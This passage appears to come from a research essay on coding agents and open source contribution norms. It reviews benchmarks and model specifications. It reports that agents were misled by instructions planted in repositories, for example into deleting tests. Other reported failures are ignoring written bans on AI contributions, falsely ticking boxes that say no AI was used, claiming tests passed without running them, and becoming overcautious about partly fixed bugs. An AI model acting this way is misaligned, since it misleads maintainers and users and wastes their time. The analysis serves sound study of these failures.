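Zhou and colleagues first tested whether giving an agent the user's preferences was enough. They used 19 tasks with 29 preference checks, all based on one user's history. On average across six models, the agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules, 55.0% with all the rules written out as text, and 70.1% with scoped rules and checks. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to follow it.

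In the main tests, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase and then stopped. The table shows how often agents violated a preference after that when using TellOnce or PGMem, the strongest competing memory system.

| Model | ClawArena, PGMem | ClawArena, TellOnce | MemoryArena, PGMem | MemoryArena, TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
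| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.1% | 68.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

Checking accounted for part of the improvement. With Luna on ClawArena, the violation rate was 49.8% when the agent saw TellOnce's selected rules as plain text, and 34.7% when the checks were added. The agents' task scores changed little. The MemoryArena tasks were about travel planning, so these results are only indirect evidence about code. On a separate set of 49 coding tasks, TellOnce raised the average quality of Sol's first attempt from 37.0 to 38.6 and of its final result from 62.8 to 68.2, but that test didn't measure whether the agent followed preferences.

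A rule that TellOnce limits to "this project" still reflects what one user wants there. Whether it is evidence of the community's norm depends on who the user is and why they made the correction. A maintainer who says "we never do that here" provides good evidence. So does a contributor who is passing on a reviewer's objection, though the agent should look for the original comment. A correction that a contributor would make in any project is almost no evidence of this project's norms.

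Contributors' views of what matters also differ from maintainers'. In the survey reported in *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025), 12.75% of maintainers but only 3.74% of contributors named the rationale for a change as a key factor in acceptance. Novelty was named by 1.96% of maintainers and 11.23% of contributors. An agent that learned a project's norms only from contributors' corrections would probably explain too little about why a change is needed. It would be safer for the agent to record who holds each expectation, and to call it a project norm only after finding support from maintainers.

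### Reading the record before acting

An agent could also learn a project's norms by submitting something and seeing how maintainers react. A mistake does little harm in a simulated apple orchard, but in an open source project volunteers have to spend time dealing with it. One practitioner quoted by Afroz and colleagues said that rejecting AI-generated pull requests "takes more time than just writing the code". Another used to enjoy reviewing beginners' mistakes because they came from a genuine effort to learn, but now felt like someone "doing free work for robots". Some groups had stopped assigning issues or were taking the year off because of burnout.

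The lesson may also reach only one user. At Click, the 291 flagged pull requests came from 256 accounts, so most of those accounts were flagged there only once. Unless their agents share what they learn, maintainers have to teach the same norm to each new account. Rejection can also drive people away. In Ansible, 73.0% of contributors submitted another pull request after a rejection, compared with 85.6% after an acceptance. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Li et al. (2022) found that contributors who abandoned a pull request most often blamed a lack of response from the project.

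Before submitting anything, an agent can learn much of this from pull requests that maintainers have already handled. To test whether a change needs an issue, it should compare similar changes by outsiders that had an issue with those that did not. It should start with closures that give a reason, count a batch closed by one maintainer as roughly one piece of evidence, and set aside pull requests that their authors merged or withdrew. Nakashima and colleagues found that filtering out pull requests closed by their own authors within a week removes many uninformative cases but also some useful ones.

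If the record is inconclusive, the agent can compare how much of the maintainers' time each mistake would waste. If the probability that an issue is required is 0.23, opening one first is worthwhile when skipping a required issue would waste more than about 3.3 times (0.77 / 0.23) as much time as reading an unnecessary one. That is probably true of a new feature, which could take hours to review, but not of a corrected typo.

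## When a project's norm should override the user's request

Opening an issue before a pull request takes little effort and usually benefits a user who wants a fix merged. Following other norms would mean that the user doesn't get what they asked for. For example, a user may tell a coding agent to fix a bug and open a pull request in a project that reserves such bugs for beginners, or that accepts nothing from agents. The maintainers did not deploy the agent or give it the task, so why should it put their norm ahead of the user's request?

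### The argument for deference

The case for following the project can be set out in four steps:

1. A project may set the terms on which it accepts contributions.
2. Someone who submits a contribution takes on those terms.
3. An agent that submits a contribution for a user takes on the same terms.
4. The agent should therefore follow the project's norms when it submits, even if the user asked only for a fix.

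The first premise rests on the fact that maintainers, often unpaid, do the work of reading what people send back. An open source license doesn't oblige anyone to do this, so maintainers can decide what to spend their time on. They reach opposite decisions. According to Scientific Python, a community that publishes shared guidance for scientific software, the Linux kernel credits AI assistance in a line at the end of the commit message, while Kubernetes forbids such lines and wants the disclosure in the pull request description.

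Maintainers set an unwritten rule by objecting when people break it. Common practice alone does not set one, and an agent that treated every common practice as a rule would hold its user to things that no maintainer wanted.

A project can also have an unfair norm. Andrew Lamb's review plan for DataFusion puts people without a track record near the back of the queue, which a capable newcomer could reasonably resent. But a project has the right to set its own terms, including some bad ones, and a contributor who dislikes them can object openly or take the code elsewhere. Quietly breaking the norm takes up a reviewer's time without changing the norm.

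Honesty is one limit on an agent's deference to a project's norms. Scientific Python mentions that some projects prefer not to know when a contributor used AI, so that nobody can single them out later. In those projects, an agent can leave out the disclosure, but it should not deny its involvement if a reviewer asks.

The obligation in the second premise arises because a contributor who opens a pull request is asking strangers for a favor, and it is unreasonable to accept a favor while ignoring its conditions. The obligation doesn't depend on a promise, since opening a pull request involves none apart from any license agreement the project asks people to sign. It covers only conditions that the contributor knew about or could have found with reasonable effort. Maintainers can still close a pull request for violating an expectation that appears nowhere, but they have little reason to blame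 the person who sent it.

### Norms that depend on embarrassment

The third premise is the most doubtful, because many norms work through reputation. In a satirical draft internet standard for "artificial contributors", Nesbitt (2026) writes that existing guidelines assumed "the contributor could experience embarrassment". A person may split up a huge pull request partly to avoid annoying a reviewer they will meet again. An agent has no such worry. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, was anonymous, so they had little reputation to lose either.

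Embarrassment explains why people follow a norm, but seldom why the norm exists. When a contributor takes a task meant for beginners, a beginner loses the chance to learn from it, whether or not the contributor feels bad. The reason for the norm therefore still applies when an agent does the work, and the user can agree to the project's terms even if the agent can't. Similarly, lawyers filing papers for a client keep to the court's page limit even though the client asked only to win, and the limit would make just as much sense if lawyers felt no shame.

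Nesbitt likewise makes the operator responsible for the agent's conduct, but points out that the rules depend on operators disclosing that they use an agent. Operators willing to disclose this would mostly have behaved well anyway, so the draft constrains the people who least need it. That seems too pessimistic about defaults built into the agents. Many users break norms because they never open the contribution guide, and an agent that reads it for them by default could prevent this without extra effort from them. An operator could still configure the agent to ignore that default.

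### Editing is not submitting

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than it seems, because a norm about who should take a beginner's issue doesn't apply to what people do with their own copy of the project. The user may lawfully fork it or keep a patch private forever, as Miguel de Icaza's team now does with its improvements to Godot. If the user asks only for a fix, the agent should write it.

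The conflict begins when the agent opens a pull request, comments on the issue or asks a maintainer to assign it. Before then, the agent can do everything the user wants and leave the result on a local branch. It might still follow the project's coding style to make a later merge easier, but it does so for the user's benefit, and the user can tell it not to.

A project's norms usually don't conflict with the user's request when a change is submitted. Someone who wants a fix merged presumably also wants the changelog entry, since a reviewer would send the fix back without it. The hard cases are norms that require the contributor to wait, disclose something or leave the work to somebody else.

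### Who can speak for a project

To obey a project's norms, an agent has to read the project's text, some of which may have been written by people other than the maintainers. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model will read while working on something else. *RepoGuardBench* tests such attacks on coding agents that run on a user's own computer. The planted instructions, all harmless versions of real attacks, appeared in READMEs, issues, code comments, test logs and instruction files. Code comments and instruction files were the most dangerous places. Within the main family of models, larger models attempted the planted action far more often than smaller ones.

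Those models were small and open-weight, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. The problem is more general, though, because maintainers use instruction files to state the norms that an agent ought to follow. Limiting which files an agent may touch helps only partly. Under the strictest limits, few attacks succeeded, but most of those used an instruction file to get the agent to delete tests, which a program that checks only file paths can't distinguish from ordinary editing.

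An agent can reduce the risk by asking who was able to put the text where it found it.

| Text | Who can usually put it there | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution guide or instruction file on the main branch | People who can merge changes | A written rule of the project |
| The same file on an unmerged branch or in someone's fork | Whoever made the branch | Nothing about the project's rules |
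| Review comment by a maintainer | That maintainer | What one maintainer expects |
| Code comment on the main branch | Its author, with a maintainer's approval | How the nearby code should work |
| Issue or comment by anybody else | Anyone with an account | A claim to check |
| Test log or other program output | Any program that ran, including outside code | A claim to check |

Even text that falls in the first row can be unsafe, because a busy maintainer can merge a harmful line without noticing it. The agent should therefore also consider what the text asks for. A project has a legitimate interest in what a contribution contains, how it arrives and who sends it, but not in the user's passwords or files elsewhere on the user's computer. The agent should not defer at all to a contribution guide that asks for these.

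Instructions to do less are generally safer for an agent to follow than instructions to do more. If a stranger falsely comments that agents may not work on an issue, the worst result is usually a delayed fix. But an attacker could use such a comment to stop agents from working on a security flaw, so the agent should tell its user about the comment and who wrote it. Scientific Python warns against combining untrusted text with access to credentials. An agent that can open pull requests necessarily has such access, which is a good reason for a person to approve that step.

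### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, most recently updated on October 29, 2026, describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

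A contribution guide that an agent opens is tool output, so under this scheme it has no authority of its own. The user can give it authority by saying "follow this project's guide", and a harness developer can do the same for AGENTS.md.

Under the new version, maintainers' expectations can also count less directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request to "fix this bug and open a pull request" creates such a situation because it doesn't mention the project's norms. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also added a default on social norms.

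Users can probably override that default. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. This suggests that an OpenAI model should follow a project's norm if the user hasn't addressed it, but that an explicit instruction to submit anyway would often override the norm.

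KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's new guidance on context, preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. That rule covers a model's guesses about what its user wants, and it would be odd to give more weight to a guess about what strangers want. When something is unclear or an action could have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

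In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it does not want the model to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So an agent may warn the user that a pull request could annoy the maintainers, but it should not silently drop the pull request because it predicts the user would come to regret it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on judgment. Anthropic wants its model Claude to understand most situations well enough to construct any rules the company might have written. The Decoder reports that Claude weighs instructions from parties including Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on the model) and users. Claude is supposed to treat instructions in documents and tool outputs as information, not commands, but that information can still determine how Claude should respond. For example, if a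 project's contributing guide states that maintainers close agents' pull requests, a user who wants a fix merged needs to know that.

Maintainers are not on either company's list unless they are the user, as when a maintainer assigns an issue to an agent. Leaving them off is sensible for security and compatible with the argument for deference, under which maintainers have a claim on the person who submits work but no authority over that person's agent. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its document.

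When the user knows about a written ban on agent submissions and still wants to go ahead, it seems best for the agent to leave the submission to them. A person can open a pull request by hand in a minute or two, so declining barely inconveniences them, and they then have to decide for themselves whether to break the rule. If a project refuses all AI-generated code, as QEMU does, submitting it by hand breaks the rule too. The agent should point this out and refuse to help disguise where the code came from.

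### Four ways to handle an unconfirmed norm

An inferred norm is harder to act on than a written ban because it may be wrong or out of date. Even in RepoNorm's more cautious packages, about one entry in seven contained a mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a "good first issue" and open a pull request. The project's guide doesn't mention AI, but maintainers recently closed two agents' pull requests for similar issues without giving a reason. Scientific Python advises against using AI on such issues and reports that LLVM and Mozilla explicitly forbid it. The agent estimates a 0.8 probability that this project has a similar norm.

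The agent could silently comply with the project's norm, either by writing the patch without submitting it or by choosing another issue. This protects the maintainers, but the user doesn't learn why the pull request is missing and can't correct the agent if it misjudged the norm.

The agent could **tell the user**, show them the patch and the evidence, and let them decide. The user may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a maintainer invited the patch last week. This doesn't work when an operator answers every question with "you respond, dont ask me", as MJ Rathbun's operator did. An unattended agent should then keep the patch on a branch and report why it stopped.

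The agent could ask the maintainer, who is the best source of an answer. But questions take up maintainers' time, and a hundred agents asking the same one separately would be a nuisance. In projects like matplotlib that forbid agents to post comments, asking would also break a rule. The user should ask instead, after checking that nobody has asked before, and preferably in public so that the next contributor can find the answer.

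Finally, the agent could **proceed with disclosure**, opening the pull request with a clear statement that an agent wrote it. Disclosure makes the norm easier to enforce but doesn't give the agent permission to break it. Even if maintainers close the pull request, the solution is already public, and a beginner who was working on the issue may give up.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to proceed, hold back or ask. Suppose that an unwelcome pull request wastes 60 minutes of other people's time, that holding back a welcome one loses the user and the project 30 minutes, and that asking always takes 10 minutes and produces a correct answer. If p is the probability that the norm exists, the expected loss in minutes is 60p for proceeding, 30(1 − p) for holding back and 10 for asking.

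| Probability of the norm | Proceed with disclosure | Hold back | Ask a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 minutes | 27 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.8 | 48 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

With these figures, the agent should proceed if the probability is below about 0.17, hold back if it is above about 0.67, and have someone ask in between. At 0.8 it should hold back and tell the user that it did. If a one-minute note leads the user to correct half of the wrong guesses, the expected time lost falls from 6 minutes to 4, including the note. Holding back silently is therefore hard to justify whenever there is a user to tell.

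The answer depends on the stakes. If the bug is destroying people's data, wrongly holding back might lose 300 minutes instead of 30, so asking would be better than holding back unless the agent was at least about 97% sure that the norm existed. If an unwelcome pull request would drive away a promising newcomer, a loss of perhaps 240 minutes, asking would be better than proceeding once the probability that the norm existed exceeded about 4%.

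An agent will rarely know these downsides, which is a reason to prefer reversible steps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists similar considerations for side effects, including avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises, and weighs them against finishing the task quickly. For example, the agent can delete a patch on a local branch or submit it tomorrow, but publishing a solution to an issue meant for beginners permanently spoils it as an exercise.

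The calculation also counts everyone's minutes equally, although only the user chose to spend the time. Counting a maintainer's time double would make the agent more cautious about proceeding and less likely to ask questions that it could answer by reading old threads.

If the user hears the evidence and still wants to submit, the agent should generally submit the pull request and disclose its role, because the norm is unconfirmed and the user may be right. The maintainers can close the pull request with one sentence of explanation.

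## Whether agents follow rules to disclose, verify, hand over or stop

An agent may infer a norm correctly and still not follow it. Written rules on AI contributions are a convenient way to test this, because the agent doesn't have to infer anything. An agent that ignores a written ban on AI contributions is unlikely to respect an unwritten expectation to leave alone issues meant for beginners. The test is less informative about coding conventions, which agents often follow by copying nearby code without reading any rule.

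### A benchmark for AI contribution rules

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, collected 455 rules from 102 communities and used them to build RepoComplianceBench. The benchmark has 106 issues from 49 repositories, and each issue tests one rule. The rules are of four types:

- Refusal: the project does not accept AI-generated contributions.
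- Disclosure: contributors must state that they used AI.
- Verification: contributors must run certain checks before submitting.
- Handover: a person must do a particular step, such as writing the fix or opening the pull request.

Refusal and handover rules are restraint rules, which ask an agent to stop, withdraw or leave a step to a human.

A project may split its rules across several files. In llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, the refusal and handover rules are in AGENTS.md, while the disclosure and verification rules are in the contribution guide and the pull request template.

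In each run, an agent receives an issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, with all later history removed. It must commit a fix and complete a pull request description that starts from the project's template. Yang and colleagues chose simple, self-contained bugs and checked that the project's files already contained the rule at that point.

The researchers tested the agents under four conditions. In the unaided condition, they left the repository unchanged. In the reminder condition, they added a sentence to AGENTS.md stating that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's AI policy, without describing what the policy requires. In the quotation condition, they added the exact text of the rule instead. In the feedback condition, they sent an agent that had broken the rule unaided one message in the same session, naming the clause and asking it to correct its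 submission.

A program checked directly observable facts, and a model judged the rest by answering fixed questions with evidence from the session. Uncertain or partial compliance counted as failure. A refusal counted only if the agent said it was declining because of the project's policy, since an agent that couldn't fix the bug might also produce nothing. The standard for verification was more lenient, because a required check counted even if it failed.

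### What the results table shows

The agents almost never looked for the rules. They opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, excluding issues whose rule was already in an automatically loaded file. Agents committed 242 of the 248 violations in unaided runs without opening the policy, and the other six after opening it.

The table gives the number of compliant runs out of all valid runs. For feedback, it gives the number of runs that the message corrected out of the runs that received a message.

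| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unaided | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Reminder | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Quotation | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Feedback | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Disclosure | Unaided | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
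| | Reminder | 4 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 18 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| | Quotation | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| | Feedback | 17 of 23 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Verification | Unaided | 14 of 26 | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| | Reminder | 12 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 12 of 26 |
| | Quotation | 12 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| | Feedback | 13 of 14 | 27 of 27 | 2 of 2 | 16 of 19 |
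| Handover | Unaided | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| | Feedback | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

The agents rarely opened the policies, so the unaided results for disclosure and verification mostly reflect what they do by default. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 23 of 25 runs because it usually runs checks anyway, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex usually doesn't run them.

Reminders and quotations barely changed how often the agents verified their work. Quotations increased disclosure for every agent except DeepSeek, while reminders increased it only for the two GPT models. Feedback was much more effective. It corrected 58 of the 62 runs that had failed on verification and 64 of the 86 that had failed on disclosure, but only 13 of the 117 that had ignored a ban.

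Yang and colleagues overstate some of these results in their introduction and abstract. They write in the introduction that a reminder, a quotation or feedback raises disclosure to 77–97% and verification to 90–100%. Only feedback raised verification that far, and several of the disclosure results were much lower. They write in the abstract that the agents never refused under any condition. However, GPT-5.5 refused once after a reminder and three times after a quotation, and the other three agents withdrew some contributions after feedback.

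The samples are small, and each agent attempted each issue once per condition. Zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%, and zero handovers in 9 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet's seven withdrawals in 30 runs, the best result for refusal, are compatible with a rate between about 10% and 42%. GPT-5.5's three refusals after a quotation could easily be due to chance.

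The handover results may be worse than they look. Yang and colleagues could not estimate how reminders or quotations affected handover, and their run counts suggest the reason is that nearly all the handover rules were already in files that the harness loads. If so, the agents had the rule in context from the start and still did the step reserved for a person.

### Disclosures that name the wrong model

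Some agents disclosed that AI had written the code but attributed it to another company's model. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek signed pull requests as "Claude", "Anthropic Claude" or "Claude Code (claude-opus)". This misattribution is the main reason feedback corrected only 11 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 25 disclosure failures. In other runs, agents ticked a box in the template declaring that humans had done all the work.

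The benchmark treats both as violations, but they probably have different causes and do different amounts of harm. A model can't reliably identify the product it is running in unless the harness provides the name, and it may have learned from public commits that such lines often name Claude. A maintainer who reads the wrong name still knows to review the pull request as AI-generated work, but one who sees the ticked box would think no AI was used. Because a wrong name still discloses AI use, the share of runs in which agents admitted using AI is somewhat higher than the disclosure figures in the table.

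Wrong model names are easy to prevent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness, which has access to the model's name, should fill it in. They also found that agents sometimes wrote that all tests had passed without having run the relevant ones. A harness could prevent this too by attaching its own record of the commands it ran.

### Adding steps and undoing work

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it. The feedback results fit this well, since withdrawing a patch undoes the agent's work, while running a test or adding a line about AI leaves it intact.

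The other conditions fit less well. An agent that sees a quoted ban at the start of a session has no work to undo, yet only 3 of 116 such runs ended in a refusal. Verification adds a step, but quoting the verification rule had almost no effect. Feedback may have worked better on verification because it arrived as a direct message about a specific violation, when the agent had nothing else to do.

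A simpler explanation is that the agents treat a finished patch as the only successful outcome. They ignore the ban because obeying it would leave them without a patch, and they skip the checks because they can produce a patch without them. When a message then tells them the work isn't finished until the checks have run, they run them.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are less likely to withdraw their work. They base this mainly on a comparison of the two Codex agents, in which GPT-5.5 withdrew 0 of 30 contributions and the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew 2 of 30. That difference is too small to support the claim, and GPT-5.5 was the only model to refuse after a quotation.

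### When a patch is not a submission

Nothing in the benchmark reaches a real project, so it counts commits and a completed description as a submission. This may be unfair to some agents. For example, an agent might fix the bug on a local branch and warn its user not to submit the patch because the project bans AI contributions. The benchmark would record a violation, although the maintainers would have nothing to review.

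The wording of real bans supports this objection. Immich's ban applies to opening pull requests. According to Open Source Says No, a website that tracks projects' AI policies, the search engine Meilisearch refuses to consider AI-generated content "in external contributions", and the browser engine Servo also bans it from contributions. None of these rules covers a patch that stays on the user's computer.

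However, the objection makes little difference to the unaided results, because an agent that never opened the policy could not have warned its user about it. The agents also had to write a pull request description, so they had reason to think somebody would submit the patch.

It matters more for quotations and feedback, where the agents knew about the ban. An agent could reasonably keep a patch that belongs to its user even after learning that the project won't accept it. Yang and colleagues also describe the feedback message inconsistently, in one place as a request to fix the submission and in another as a request to withdraw it. An agent asked to fix a submission might think it should improve the patch. A better test would give agents a simulated way to open a pull request and record separately whether they wrote the patch, warned the user and submitted the patch.

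### Newer models and training to stop

All four models in the benchmark are now old, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published results for their successors. Related tests of newer models suggest that the problem persists but depends heavily on how the task is set up. For example, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested agents using an instruction file with a rule that went beyond what the tasks asked for. Three agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5, stuck to the task, while Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule.

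Evidence from real projects is mixed too. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 6,541 commits by three agents in 268 repositories against the projects' instruction files. On average, the agents complied with 59.8% of the checkable instructions, but they followed most instructions either always or never. The average includes cases where the agents would have done the same thing without the instruction.

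Agents also have trouble stopping when no rule is involved. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that were no longer in the code. The agents changed the working code in 35–65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code unchanged 60.5% of the time. Telling the model to reproduce the bug first lowered that rate to 47.5%, but adding that it should make no change if there was nothing to fix raised the rate to 88.5%.

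That instruction also made the agents too passive. When a bug was only partly fixed, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly made no change in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%. If a harness encouraged agents to respect bans in the same way, they might also turn down work in projects that welcome agents.

Giving agents a formal way to hand work over also helps. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on bugs that they could not fix without outside help, for instance because the folder was read-only. The agents nearly always gathered enough evidence to recognize this, but 34.0% of them kept going until they ran out of steps. When the researchers added a tool for passing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, that share fell to 6.7%. But in ten runs, agents with the tool gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry.

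These results are encouraging for handover rules, since most of today's harnesses could offer such a tool. They are weaker evidence about bans, because an agent loses nothing by stopping when the bug is already fixed or the folder is locked. Under a ban, the agent has to stop even when the bug is real, it could fix the bug and the user wants the fix.

Training agents to stop may work better than instructing them to. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), telling an agent to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed reduced its effort by only 8.4%. The researchers also trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on examples from its own past runs, 215 in which it should have stopped and 896 in which it should have continued. This reduced effort by 30.0% and lowered the success rate by about 1.2 percentage points, although that drop varied between training runs. The training taught the model to stop after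 finishing a task, but to make agents respect bans, developers would have to reward them for declining tasks they could complete. Yang and colleagues propose this but did not try it.

### Enforcement outside the agent

Projects that can't rely on agents to follow their rules can enforce some of those rules automatically. Rules about verification are the easiest to enforce, because the project can run the checks itself. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era*, reports that nobody at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has to spend time on a pull request until it passes all 200 automated jobs. Curl ended its rewards for security reports because of made-up submissions, but it still accepts pull requests from anyone.

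Bots can also check a pull request's description. In the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, bots most often cited a violation of the contribution guidelines, typically a missing or incomplete template. The refined-github project automatically closes pull requests without proof of testing. An agent can satisfy such checks by filling in every field, whether or not the contents are true.

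Bans are much harder to enforce this way. A program can recognize an agent's own account or a co-author line, but not AI-generated code that someone submits under their own name. Bots closed or flagged 54 of the slop pull requests just because they looked AI-generated. Maintainers who don't want to rely on such guesses can limit who can submit anything, which GitHub has made much easier in 2026.

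In February, GitHub (2026) let maintainers turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators, who have write access to the repository. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a limit on how many pull requests each person without write access can have open at once, like DataFusion's limit of three. Later that month, it let maintainers restrict new issues to collaborators (Visual Studio Magazine, *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only*, 2026). In August, GitHub extended the pull request limits to all of an organization's repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). In October, Chiang reports, GitHub added automatic exemptions for people with old enough accounts or enough merged pull requests in the repository.

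| Setting | Effect on an agent that ignores a ban | Effect on a human newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on open pull requests | Can still submit up to the limit | Little, since most have only one or two open |
| Exemption by account age or merged work | None if the user's account qualifies | Remains under the limit |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Can't submit, unless its user is a collaborator | Can't submit |
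| Issues from collaborators only | Can't open an issue, unless its user is a collaborator | Can't report a bug there |

Limits on open pull requests reduce the number of submissions but don't enforce a ban, because a single banned pull request is always within the limit. They also work only against people who submit a lot. At Click, almost every flagged pull request came from a different account, so a limit per account would have stopped very few of them.

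### Projects that no longer take outside code

Some projects have stopped accepting outside pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two, the drawing toolkit tldraw and the agent framework Flue. Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it fixes a bug, or a discussion if it adds a feature. The maintainers then use their own agents to write the code.

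These projects object to code from agents that somebody else has set up, not to AI-generated code in general. Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, which develops the AI SDK toolkit, explained that a team can learn to trust a particular agent configuration by seeing how well it has fixed a certain kind of bug. Vercel reported that four weeks after it set up its own agents, they were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged.

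Maintainers who run the agents themselves also have much less trouble communicating norms. They can write their expectations into the agent's instructions, and a correction applies to every later task rather than only to one stranger's agent. Maintainers also decide when the agent starts work, so it doesn't have to recognize that a task is off limits.

### What newcomers lose

These measures also affect people who don't use AI. If a project accepts pull requests only from collaborators, newcomers have to become collaborators before they can submit one, and the usual way to become a collaborator used to be contributing good pull requests. At Flue, a newcomer can still get a bug fixed by reporting it well, but gets no review of their code and no merged pull request to show for it.

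Filtering by reputation is less drastic but has a similar bias. One of Transformers' bots flags pull requests partly because the author's GitHub account is new, and the project doesn't allow AI-generated code in a first contribution. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken some inexperienced people's work for AI slop. Only 4.1% of the contributors protested, but a beginner whose first pull request is labeled "slop" may leave without protesting.

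Chiang worries more about limits on issues than about limits on pull requests, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. A project that closes its issue tracker to strangers will probably learn about some bugs later, or not at all.

Keeping everything open also hurts newcomers, because it wears out the people who would have taught them. Like the maintainers at EuroPython, Godot's developers find reviewing less rewarding when no newcomer learns from it, according to the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026). They want to reduce the burden on reviewers while still letting newcomers learn from them.

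Chiang would like projects to credit contributors for reviewing other people's changes and writing tests that reproduce bugs, since maintainers now need this help more than they need code. Newcomers could start with the tests, but reviewing requires knowledge of the project that people have mostly gained by having their own code reviewed. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, treats outside pull requests as a way to find potential contributors, but is still working out how to bring them into the project.

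## Measuring norm compliance across projects that differ

RepoComplianceBench tests one written rule at a time. A maintainer reviewing a pull request applies many norms at once, and these norms differ between projects. Most benchmarks for coding agents avoid this difficulty by counting a task as solved when the tests pass.

### What tests miss

Tests check what code does when it runs, but seldom whether the contributor documented the change, reused an existing function or wrote new tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how much this can matter. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave 18 tasks from two large open source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the tests from the original fixes in 38% of its runs.

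METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four had passed every test, but none of those four included adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four. However, the staff did not maintain these projects, and four patches are a tiny sample.

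Good work can also fail tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that contributors write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution may fail them even if it would suit the project just as well.

### Scoring patches against past reviews

SWE-Shield, published by Yu and colleagues in April 2026, adds a score based on what reviewers asked for in the past. It matches 495 issues from six projects with 1,787 design constraints. The researchers extracted the constraints with DesignHunter, and people then checked them. Accepted fixes changed an average of 13 lines in the easier part, which comes from Django and the mathematics library SymPy, and 198 lines in the harder part, which covers the other four projects.

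Three models vote on whether a patch satisfies each constraint, violates it or falls outside its conditions. An issue counts as "design-satisfying" only if at least one constraint applies and the patch satisfies every constraint that applies.

On the easier part, three agents passed the tests for 70.25% to 76.95% of issues. (The paper's text gives the top figure as 75.95%, but the components in its results table add up to 76.95%.) Design satisfaction across both parts ranged from 32.64% to 50.20%. The gap between passing tests and satisfying design constraints is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 13% to 24% of issues where no constraint applied to the patch count against the agent. Where at least one constraint applied, agents satisfied all that applied in roughly 43% to 57% of issues.

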